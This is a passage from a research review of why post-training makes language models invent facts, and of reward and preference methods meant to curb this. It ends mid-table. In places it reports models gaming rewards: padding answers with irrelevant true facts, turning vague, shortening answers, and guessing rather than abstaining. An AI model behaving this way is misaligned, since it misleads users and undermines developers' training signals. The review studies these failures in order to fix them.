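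None of this makes invention inevitable in a finished chat model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers would never invent anything if it replied "I don't know" to any question it didn't contain. The theorem doesn't rule out such a system, because it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. The theory explains why a model enters post-training with a tendency to invent, but it doesn't establish whether preference training then weakens or strengthens that tendency.

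The theory predicts that models will invent more details about rarely mentioned facts, which fits the high rates of invented references on specialised topics. The preference explanation also predicts this, because raters are more likely to miss errors about obscure facts. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare facts that are equally rare in the training text but differ in how easily raters can check them.

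### Imitating facts the model doesn't know

Schulman partly blamed supervised fine-tuning for invented details. If a contractor writes an example answer containing a date the model doesn't know, the model is trained to state a date without any basis for it. The model might learn that date, but it might also learn to give dates it doesn't know.

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues designed an experiment to test how unknown facts affect a model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) recreated it in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model simple questions derived from Wikipedia, repeating each question several times with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right, and discarded the rest.

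They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts. Accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the data, while the model was learning the format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the training data contained no unknown facts.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained only some parts of the model. Feed-forward layers seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge, while attention layers move information between words. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

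| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Known facts only, whole model | not applicable | 95.8% |
| Both kinds, whole model | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Both kinds, feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Both kinds, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

So the damage comes from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself, and it is largely avoidable. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, it learned nearly as many new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. RLHF normally includes a similar penalty.

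The effect was smaller with realistic data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, accuracy on held-out facts was 79.5%, compared with 82.0% for the base model. Accuracy had first risen above the base model's, then fallen 7.4 points from its peak.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested two explanations for the forgetting. The model might be learning to answer regardless of what it knows, as Schulman's account might suggest, or new facts might be interfering with similar old ones. They trained models on made-up facts about entities with either realistic names or random identifiers. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If learning to answer regardless were the cause, the type of name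 shouldn't have mattered.

This is good evidence about forgetting but weak evidence against Schulman, who worries about questions the model can't answer. The model could answer all the held-out questions before fine-tuning, and a model that has learned to answer everything will still get those right. A direct test would ask about people the model has never encountered, allow it to abstain, and compare how often it names a date after SFT with and without unknown facts.

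Imitation can also confound studies of preference training. DPO trains a model to favour the preferred answers, and if a stronger model wrote them, they may contain facts that the tuned model lacks. The tuned model could then invent more details after DPO, even if the raters had checked every detail in the answers. Researchers can reduce this problem by using only the tuned model's own answers.

### Rewards that give no credit for abstaining

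A correctness-only reward gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then scores 1/365 on average, while abstaining scores 0. This is equivalent to setting the penalty $L$ to zero in the earlier illustration of when to answer. Even if the scorer catches every false answer, the model gets more reward on average by answering whenever it has any chance of being right.

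GRPO is an example of how this works in training. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question: one right, six wrong and one "I don't know". After standardising, the right answer scores +2.65 and each of the others scores −0.38, so training discourages the abstention exactly as much as each wrong answer. If none of the eight is right, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. The pressure against abstaining therefore comes from questions that the model sometimes gets right, but the habit of answering anyway can then spread to questions that it can't answer.

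**Benchmarks.** Kalai and colleagues argue that developers face the same incentive when they compare models on public benchmarks. They examined ten influential ones, mostly from two popular leaderboards, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. It is told to give a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" could score lower than an invented answer.

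Kalai and colleagues base this on their reading of the instructions, and they don't report testing how the grader scores abstentions. Abstaining also makes little sense in several of the nine tests, such as those of whether a model follows formatting instructions. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train on similar rewards or use the scores to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers, but this would reduce invention only to the extent that developers respond to the changed tests.

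WildBench is less of an alternative explanation to the preference argument than the other nine benchmarks are. Its AI judge may prefer a flawed answer to an abstention, as raters do according to the preference argument.

**Training on mathematics.** Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition math problems, with a reward based only on a rule that checked the final answer. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a missing number. After training, all four models abstained less often. On one set of unanswerable word problems, the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after.

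Shi and colleagues suggest that reward models or preference data may be responsible, but neither was used in this training. Two of the four models were base models, which had no earlier preference training either. A model can therefore come to abstain less often without any rater being involved. The drop is smaller than the paper's headline figure of more than 80% suggests, because that figure is a relative reduction and the models rarely abstained to begin with. Before the training, the Qwen chat model answered 70% of the impossible problems.

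One of the paper's examples shows how a model can invent part of a question. In the original problem, someone erases one of a series of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the solver has to identify it from the average of the rest. Shi and colleagues deleted the words that specify the starting number. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

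Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding abstention on those, reversed the effect for three of the four models:

| Shi and colleagues | Abstains on impossible word problems, ordinary → mixed training | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions, ordinary → mixed training | Accuracy on school mathematics, ordinary → mixed training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
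| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, base | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The improvement on factual questions may be misleading. Shi and colleagues tested whether models abstain on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live, but all of their answerable questions were about mathematics or physics. A model that learned to say "I don't know" to every question outside those two subjects would get the same scores. They conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but to support this they would need to show that the models still answer ordinary factual questions.

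### Abstention at each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for separating the effects of correctness-only rewards from those of preference training. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some have false premises or no known answer. Others omit essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about a dose of medicine given in milligrams per kilogram.

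They ran the published Tülu 3 checkpoints through the benchmark. In most categories, the model abstained more often after SFT, still more often after DPO, and less often after the final stage, RLVR, which rewarded correct answers. The main exception was questions with missing context, where SFT sharply reduced abstention. They found consistent results for a larger, 70-billion-parameter Tülu model.

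This counts against the preference argument, which implies that DPO would make abstention rarer. But raters can often tell that a question has a false premise or leaves out needed information, such as the dog's weight, so they may well reward a model for pointing it out. They can't tell when a model doesn't know a docket number. *AbstentionBench* mostly covers questions that nobody could answer as asked, and preference training might increase abstention on those while reducing it on questions about obscure facts.

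The results also seem to conflict with those of Huang, Li and colleagues, who found that DPO added more confident errors than any other stage of Tülu 3's training. Both findings can be true if DPO makes a model more willing to challenge bad questions and also more confident when it answers good ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also count caveats and partial answers as abstention, so a model that writes longer, more qualified replies would appear to abstain more. Their small model for detecting abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

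Their other main finding is that two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, abstained 24% less often on average than the chat models they were built from. Letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one test and fell on another. The chains of thought often expressed uncertainty that the final answers left out.

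A model that answers an impossible question may therefore have the information it needs to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Kirichenko and colleagues also raised abstention rates just by describing in the system prompt when a model shouldn't answer. These results suggest that training has done less to damage models' ability to recognise a bad question than to change when they abstain.

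### False claims inside rewarded answers

A reward for a correct final answer also reinforces whatever the model wrote before it. A reasoning model might state that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retract the claim, and then correctly name Everest as the world's highest mountain. Standard reinforcement learning makes the whole response more probable, including the false claim about Arizona.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn such claims. They trained six open models with GRPO on two sets of factual questions and collected false claims from the reasoning behind correct answers. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question with the false claim as one of the options. For a claim $h$ that first appeared at checkpoint $t$, the memorisation score is

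$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} a_j(h) - a_t(h)$$

where $a_j(h)$ is 1 if the model at checkpoint $j$ picks the false claim and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the last checkpoint. The score is the average rate of picking the claim afterwards, minus the rate just before the model trained on it.

Recall of the rewarded false claims rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For false claims that the models made on questions outside the training set, it rose by only 0.17. Other results help explain how this happens:

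- Models learned claims that they had retracted about as strongly as claims that they hadn't, so correcting an error in the chain of thought didn't undo the effect.
- The effect was generally strongest on hard questions. In GRPO with eight answers, a lone correct answer scores +2.65, but if seven are correct, each scores only +0.38. A false claim in the lone correct answer therefore gets seven times the push.
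- When one option was "None of the above", models chose it 7.23 points less often after training on the false claim.
- A small KL penalty reduced the memorisation score by only about half a point.

A rise of 4.83 points is modest, but between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the chains of thought contained a false claim, according to checks by GPT-4.1 mini.

Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a model that picks a false claim from a list wouldn't necessarily write it unprompted. They also found that the claims became more probable as free text, which is closer to what matters for users. A bigger concern is that the unrewarded claims came from different questions, so some of the difference could come from training on a topic rather than from rewarding the claim. False claims from wrong answers to the same questions would be a better comparison.

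This mechanism overlaps with the preference argument, because a rater who prefers a long answer also reinforces any false claims in it. Here, though, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the judge can reinforce a false claim without liking or overlooking it. Even a perfect fact-checker of final answers would reinforce the Arizona claim.

### Whether reasoning training increases invention

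If these mechanisms matter much in practice, reasoning models should hallucinate more than ordinary chat models. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 evaluations of o3 and o4-mini as evidence that they do. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six pairs of models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1, and found much higher hallucination rates in the reasoning models on three benchmarks.

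Those benchmarks don't measure invented details well. One is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In another, the model only chooses between two answers that someone else wrote. Four of the six reasoning models had also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, so those pairs don't isolate reinforcement learning. The same is true of at least one of the two reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested.

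Li and Ng also offer a theory of why correctness-only rewards cause hallucination. They argue that a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training has no signal to correct it. This is convincing, but it explains only why some errors survive training, not why training would create new ones. Their theory also holds that models need to keep their answers varied to find the right one, which increases the risk of hallucination. That fits poorly with Tülu 3, whose first-token entropy fell during RLVR while its confident errors increased.

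Evidence is mixed on whether training models to reason increases hallucination. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes research by Yao and colleagues in which SFT followed by RLVR reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. Li and Ng found that hallucination increased even when SFT came first. Reasoning clearly helps with some errors. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

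The type of question probably explains some of the disagreement. A model can count letters by working through them, but it can't work out a birthday that it never learned. Reasoning training could therefore reduce errors on problems that a model can work out while leading it to invent more answers to questions that depend on recall. An average over both would depend on how many of each type the test included.

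### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can operate in the same model, so the useful experiments change one of them and hold the rest fixed:

| Cause | Stage | What it predicts | Experiment to separate it from rater preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Base training | Base models invent details, mostly about rarely mentioned facts | Choose equally rare facts, give raters a reference list for half of them, and see whether preference training increases invention only on the other half |
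| Imitating unknown facts | SFT, and DPO on answers from other models | Invention rises with the share of unknown facts in the example answers | Vary that share during SFT, without any preference training, and test the model on questions it can't answer |
| No credit for abstaining | RLVR, and choosing models by benchmark score | Abstention falls even when a program checks every answer | Train copies of one SFT model on correctness-only rewards and on raters' choices, using the same questions, and compare how often they abstain |
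| Reinforcing false claims | Any reinforcement learning that rewards a whole response | Models repeat false claims from rewarded responses, even claims that no judge saw | Reward only correct final answers, and compare recall of false claims from right and wrong responses to the same questions |

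## Rewarding answers that have been checked

In the earlier illustration, abstaining never earned more reward than answering while raters caught fewer than a third of false answers. Developers can raise that share by checking the facts in each answer during training and basing the reward on the result. Checking by hand is slow. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which professional fact-checkers took about 9 minutes to check one model-written biography, and checking 505 cost about $2,000.

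Tian and colleagues automated the check and used it to build answer pairs for DPO:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, such as ten biographies of one person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into claims that each state a single fact.
3. A smaller model decides whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each claim.
4. The answer's score is the share of its claims that the article supports. This measure is called FActScore.
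5. In every pair of answers with different scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer.

One of their example answers calls Yo-Yo Ma a renowned flutist, born in Paris in 1951. That makes three claims. He plays the cello and was born in 1955, so only the birthplace is correct and the answer scores 1/3. An answer that stated only his birthplace would score 1/1.

Llama 2 7B models tuned this way had a 58% lower error rate than the official chat model on biographies and a 40% lower rate on medical questions. Part of the gain may come from specialisation, because the tuned models were trained on these two tasks. But the version trained on Wikipedia checks also made more true statements and fewer false ones than an SFT model also trained for the same tasks. Whether DPO increases invention therefore depends on why one answer in a pair is preferred.

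In these pairs, the preferred answer can still contain false claims. If 60% of its claims are true, DPO also reinforces the 40% that are false. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by training only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one.

### Accurate answers from a better-informed writer

A developer can prefer the more accurate answer in every pair and still train a model to invent details. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed this with biographies written by Llama 2 7B. In one version of the training, both answers in each pair came from the model, and the preferred answer was the one with the higher FActScore. In the other, the preferred answer came from a model that could consult retrieved documents, and the rejected answer came from the same model without them.

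| Lin and colleagues | FActScore, before → after DPO | False claims per biography, before → after DPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model's own answers | 37.9 → 41.6 | 21.8 → 20.7 |
| Answers written with documents preferred | 35.7 → 23.5 | 23.7 → 34.9 |

The answers written with documents were much more accurate, with a FActScore of 55.4. But they contained facts that the tuned model didn't know, and it seems to have learned to write as if it had the documents. The same confound came up earlier in DPO on other models' answers, and here it raised false claims by almost half.

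For a general assistant, Lin and colleagues therefore used only the model's own answers to factual prompts. They added pairs ranked by factual accuracy to the ordinary preference pairs and discarded any pair whose answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction. With Llama 2 70B, this raised FActScore by 5.6 points over ordinary SFT and DPO. An AI judge preferred the new model's answers 51.2% of the time.

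Only the first of these results has been replicated. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method and got a FActScore of 54.2, above the published 47.9, but a win rate of only 37.7%. They had to use different reward models and a different judge, which may explain some of the gap.

### Repairing existing preference labels

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, start from an ordinary preference dataset instead. Their method, F-DPO, has GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the dataset prefers a hallucinated answer to a factual one, F-DPO swaps them. For every pair with a factual winner and a hallucinated loser, it then changes the DPO loss to

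$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta - \lambda)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the same gap as before and $\lambda$ is 100. In ordinary DPO, the pull on a pair fades as the gap grows. Here, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, it stays near full strength until the gap gets close to 100. This is the opposite of the ceiling that Huang, Li and colleagues proposed, so F-DPO could make a model more overconfident even while it makes fewer false claims.

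These are the shares of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy:

| Chaduvula and colleagues | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
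| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse. This may be weak evidence that preference training increases false content, because the researchers had added deliberately corrupted answers to the data and rebalanced the mix of factual and hallucinated answers. The ordinary DPO models may therefore have trained on more pairs that favour a falsehood than real raters would produce.

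F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every model, though it left Gemma 2 2B worse than before any of this training. Swapping the labels alone lowered Qwen3 8B's rate only from 30.2% to 28.0%, so most of that model's gain came from the extra weight on factual pairs.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results without retrieving any evidence, so it would have had no good way to detect that *Varghese* doesn't exist. Its scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample, but a model trained on its labels may partly learn which falsehoods GPT-4o-mini misses.

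### All or nothing

Chen and colleagues, whose AI-judge reward raised the share of false claims in long answers, designed another reward that lowers it. They call it a binary retrieval-augmented reward:

1. Before training, search the web for each prompt and save up to ten pages.
2. During training, have the model write eight answers to the prompt.
3. For each answer, pick the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
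4. Give the whole answer and the passages to another model, Qwen3 32B, and ask it to look for contradictions.
5. Reward the answer with 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise.

GRPO then trains the model on these rewards, with a KL penalty. Reading the whole answer at once saves a lot of work. VeriScore, a relative of FActScore that uses web searches, checks every claim separately. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one VeriScore check took about 33 searches and 336,000 input tokens.

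Chen and colleagues compared their reward with SFT and DPO on answers that VeriScore had ranked, and with VeriScore as a continuous reward. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| Chen and colleagues | False claims, biographies | False claims, WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| SFT | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 55.7 |
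| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The improvement in long answers from 76.2 to 45.8 given in the paper's introduction is for biographies alone. The average over both tests fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, which is the 39% relative reduction reported in the abstract. The abstract's figures of 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong short answers are in percentage points. AlpacaEval results fell by a relative 1.4% (0.8 points) with the binary reward and 22.8% (12.5 points) with VeriScore.

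The binary reward reduces false claims in the 8B model's long answers only slightly more than the VeriScore reward does. Its main advantage is in general quality, which may be due more to how Chen and colleagues set up the VeriScore reward than to continuous scoring.

### True but beside the point

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already run into the loss of quality when they proposed the VeriScore reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The reply described him as an immigration attorney, included an admission that the model had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A reward for true claims gives this kind of reply a high score.

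For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, their full reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward accuracy, detail and relevance. Even the first term encourages padding. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 20 scores 12/21, or 0.57, and adding ten true facts about immigration law raises this to 22/31, or 0.71.

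They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the terms. These are averages over six tests, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the new model's answers to the original's:

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
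| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Adding the relevance term lowered accuracy by 1.6 points but removed the loss of quality. Chen and colleagues don't mention such a term when they describe their VeriScore baseline, so its poor AlpacaEval score may come from leaving relevance out. They also tried converting VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5, and quality still fell, so a binary reward isn't enough by itself to prevent the loss.

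They also noticed that the VeriScore reward made answers vaguer. A model can earn this reward with broad, trivially true statements that avoid invented numbers by leaving numbers out altogether.

### Shorter answers

A binary reward can make answers too short, because each extra claim is another chance to lose the whole reward. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims earns the reward 35% of the time and an answer with one claim earns it 90% of the time. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to earn the reward by writing answers too short to be useful. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. Their main 8B model kept its quality at 0.001, so the right value probably depends on the model.

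Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used no KL penalty at all. Their reward for long answers was 1 if the reference material supported every claim and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for formatting errors and lack of detail. Answers became shorter on every test. The figures below, calculated from the paper's claim counts and accuracy rates, separate the true claims from the false ones:

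| Wang and colleagues | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, questions about a supplied text | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| MiMo 7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo 7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| MiMo 7B, questions about a supplied text | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |

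The trade is excellent for biographies, where most claims were already false. It is much worse for LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, where Qwen3 lost six true claims to remove about two false ones. The reward can't distinguish these cases, because an answer with one false claim out of twenty gets the same penalty as one in which all twenty are false. The rise in true claims in Qwen3's biographies is also unreliable, because true claims fell to 2.7 in another version of the training.

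Wang and colleagues tried three ways to keep answers detailed:

- **A penalty for lack of detail.** An AI judge deducted up to 0.2 from an answer that gave no more than the question required. That is too little to stop the shortening. In the example above, cutting ten claims to one raises the chance of a clean answer by 55 percentage points, which is worth far more than 0.2.
- **A comparison with the original model.** The answer earned a bonus if a judge found it more informative than the original model's answer. The number of claims barely rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors.
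- **A reward for the number of claims.** This made answers longer late in training, but it gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

They also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of claims that were supported, which slightly improved accuracy per claim. This result conflicts with Chen and colleagues' view that such a reward works because its scoring is all-or-nothing.

### Claims that no page mentions

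Checkers also differ in how they score a claim that the retrieved pages neither support nor contradict. Chen and colleagues' verifier gives such a claim full marks, while VeriScore counts it as false.

In early 2023, no web page would have said that the invented case *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues' reward would probably have accepted the case, unless a saved page happened to conflict with one of its details. So the lower rates of false claims under the binary reward don't show that it would stop a model from inventing court cases. VeriScore would have rejected the case, but it would also have rejected a real docket number that its searches didn't find.

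Amatya and colleagues measured how often VeriScore makes this kind of mistake. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on these verdicts would learn to leave out obscure claims, including true ones.

The evidence used to check claims can matter more than the training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed.

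For topics with no reference text, Tian and colleagues tried scoring claims by the model's own consistency. They turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", sampled 20 answers from the model, and used the share that gave the most common answer as the score. As they describe it, the score doesn't depend on whether that answer matches the claim, so if the model nearly always answers "cello", a biography that calls Ma a flutist gets a high score for that claim. The method still reduced false statements, but it also reduced true ones.

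References are easier to check than most obscure facts, because legal databases and indexes of papers are meant to be nearly complete. If a case or paper is missing from them, that is good evidence that it doesn't exist. A reward based on looking up every citation in such an index could penalise invented references without penalising many real ones.

### An independent comparison

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods, including FLAME and the VeriScore reward, and found almost no benefit. In biographies, 35.1% of the original model's claims were supported, compared with 33.8% after FLAME and 34.2% with the VeriScore reward. The VeriScore reward did slightly improve results on a measure that combined accuracy and detail and ignored irrelevant claims.

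They didn't test the binary reward or F-DPO, and they trained on a much smaller scale than the original papers. Their VeriScore run used a tenth of the published training and updated only a small add-on to the model. Chen and colleagues, a separate team from the one that proposed the VeriScore reward, used it to greatly reduce false claims from Qwen3. The short training is therefore a plausible reason for the null result, but nobody has repeated the comparison at full scale to confirm this.

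Amatya and colleagues also argue that the VeriScore reward encourages padding, since 36% of the biographies written after that training contained true but irrelevant claims. Irrelevant facts can raise the reward, as Leon Wildes's biography illustrates. But 36% was at the low end of the range for methods that gave long answers (36% to 46%), so this run doesn't show that the reward made the model add more of them.

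### Giving human raters the evidence

The same tools could help human raters catch errors by listing each claim beside the passage most likely to confirm or refute it, so that raters wouldn't have to decide what to look up. Access to a search engine alone seems to help much less, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had it and still missed most factual errors.

Evidence doesn't settle every claim, however. The two researchers who labelled claims for Amatya and colleagues agreed on only 78% of them, although each item was a single claim and they had no reason to rush. The audit had no comparison group without evidence, so it can't show how many more errors the evidence helped them catch.

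Quotations save a rater from searching, but GopherCite's answer about Red Bull shows that a real quotation can support a false claim. A second model could also write a critique that points out suspect claims. Raters might trust a wrong critique, just as participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study trusted long explanations of wrong answers, but they could at least check one that links each objection to a source.

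Even with good tools, people can't check everything. At 9 minutes per answer, checking just four answers for each of the 33,000 or so prompts in InstructGPT's comparisons would have taken about 19,800 hours. People could instead check a sample of the automatic verifier's decisions before training starts, which would take far less time. Checking a few hundred claims was enough to show that VeriScore rejects some true ones.

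## Training models to abstain when unsure

Abstention training needs less evidence than a reward for checked facts, which needs evidence about every claim it scores. Developers give a model questions whose answers they already know and penalize wrong answers more than "I don't know". They hope the model will also abstain when unsure about questions with no answer key, such as a request for an obscure docket number. This can only work if the model has some internal signal of when it's guessing.

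### A penalty that sets the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer when its confidence is above $t$ and abstain otherwise.

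| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Average reward for answering at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

With a threshold $t$ of 0.9, one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones, so the model breaks even when it is right nine times out of ten. A correctness-only reward has a threshold of 0, and Schulman's reward of −4 for an unhedged wrong answer corresponds to a threshold of 0.8. As in the earlier illustration, the threshold is lower if the grader misses some wrong answers.

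### Why an honest confidence report pays

A developer can also ask the model for its confidence and leave the decision about what to do with the answer until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the confidence that the model states, the reward is

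$$a - (c-a)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The model's average score is highest when it states $c = p$. If it is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, stating 100% scores 0.20, and stating 0% scores nothing. The average score for stating $c = p$ is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the scoring also rewards giving the answer most likely to be right.

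*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula from the threshold rule. It rescales the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for abstaining, which leaves the threshold at $t$. If the model abstains whenever its stated confidence $c$ is below $t$, and every value of $t$ is equally likely, a right answer earns $2c - c^2$ on average and a wrong one earns $-c^2$, the same rewards as in RLCR. Training with these rewards therefore in effect prepares a model for users with every possible tolerance for error.

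### From "I am unsure" to a three-valued reward

In *R-Tuning*, an early method that used no reinforcement learning, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each question in a training set once. They added "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, then fine-tuned the model on the results. This still trains the model on facts it doesn't know, which was Schulman's complaint about SFT, but it also trains the model to say it is unsure of them.

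The models were scored by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On exam questions from MMLU in subjects outside the training set, LLaMA 13B scored 77.4 after R-Tuning and 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit was less reliable for smaller models. On unfamiliar topics from ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA 7B scored 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 without. R-Tuning tests what a model knows with a single attempt at each question, which is a crude measure. A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time, and in those cases R-Tuning trains it to say it's sure. A variant that asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied generally did better.

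Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50%. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are averages over the four tests, without any retrieved documents. The abstention rates are what remains after right and wrong answers:

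| Wei and colleagues | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% |
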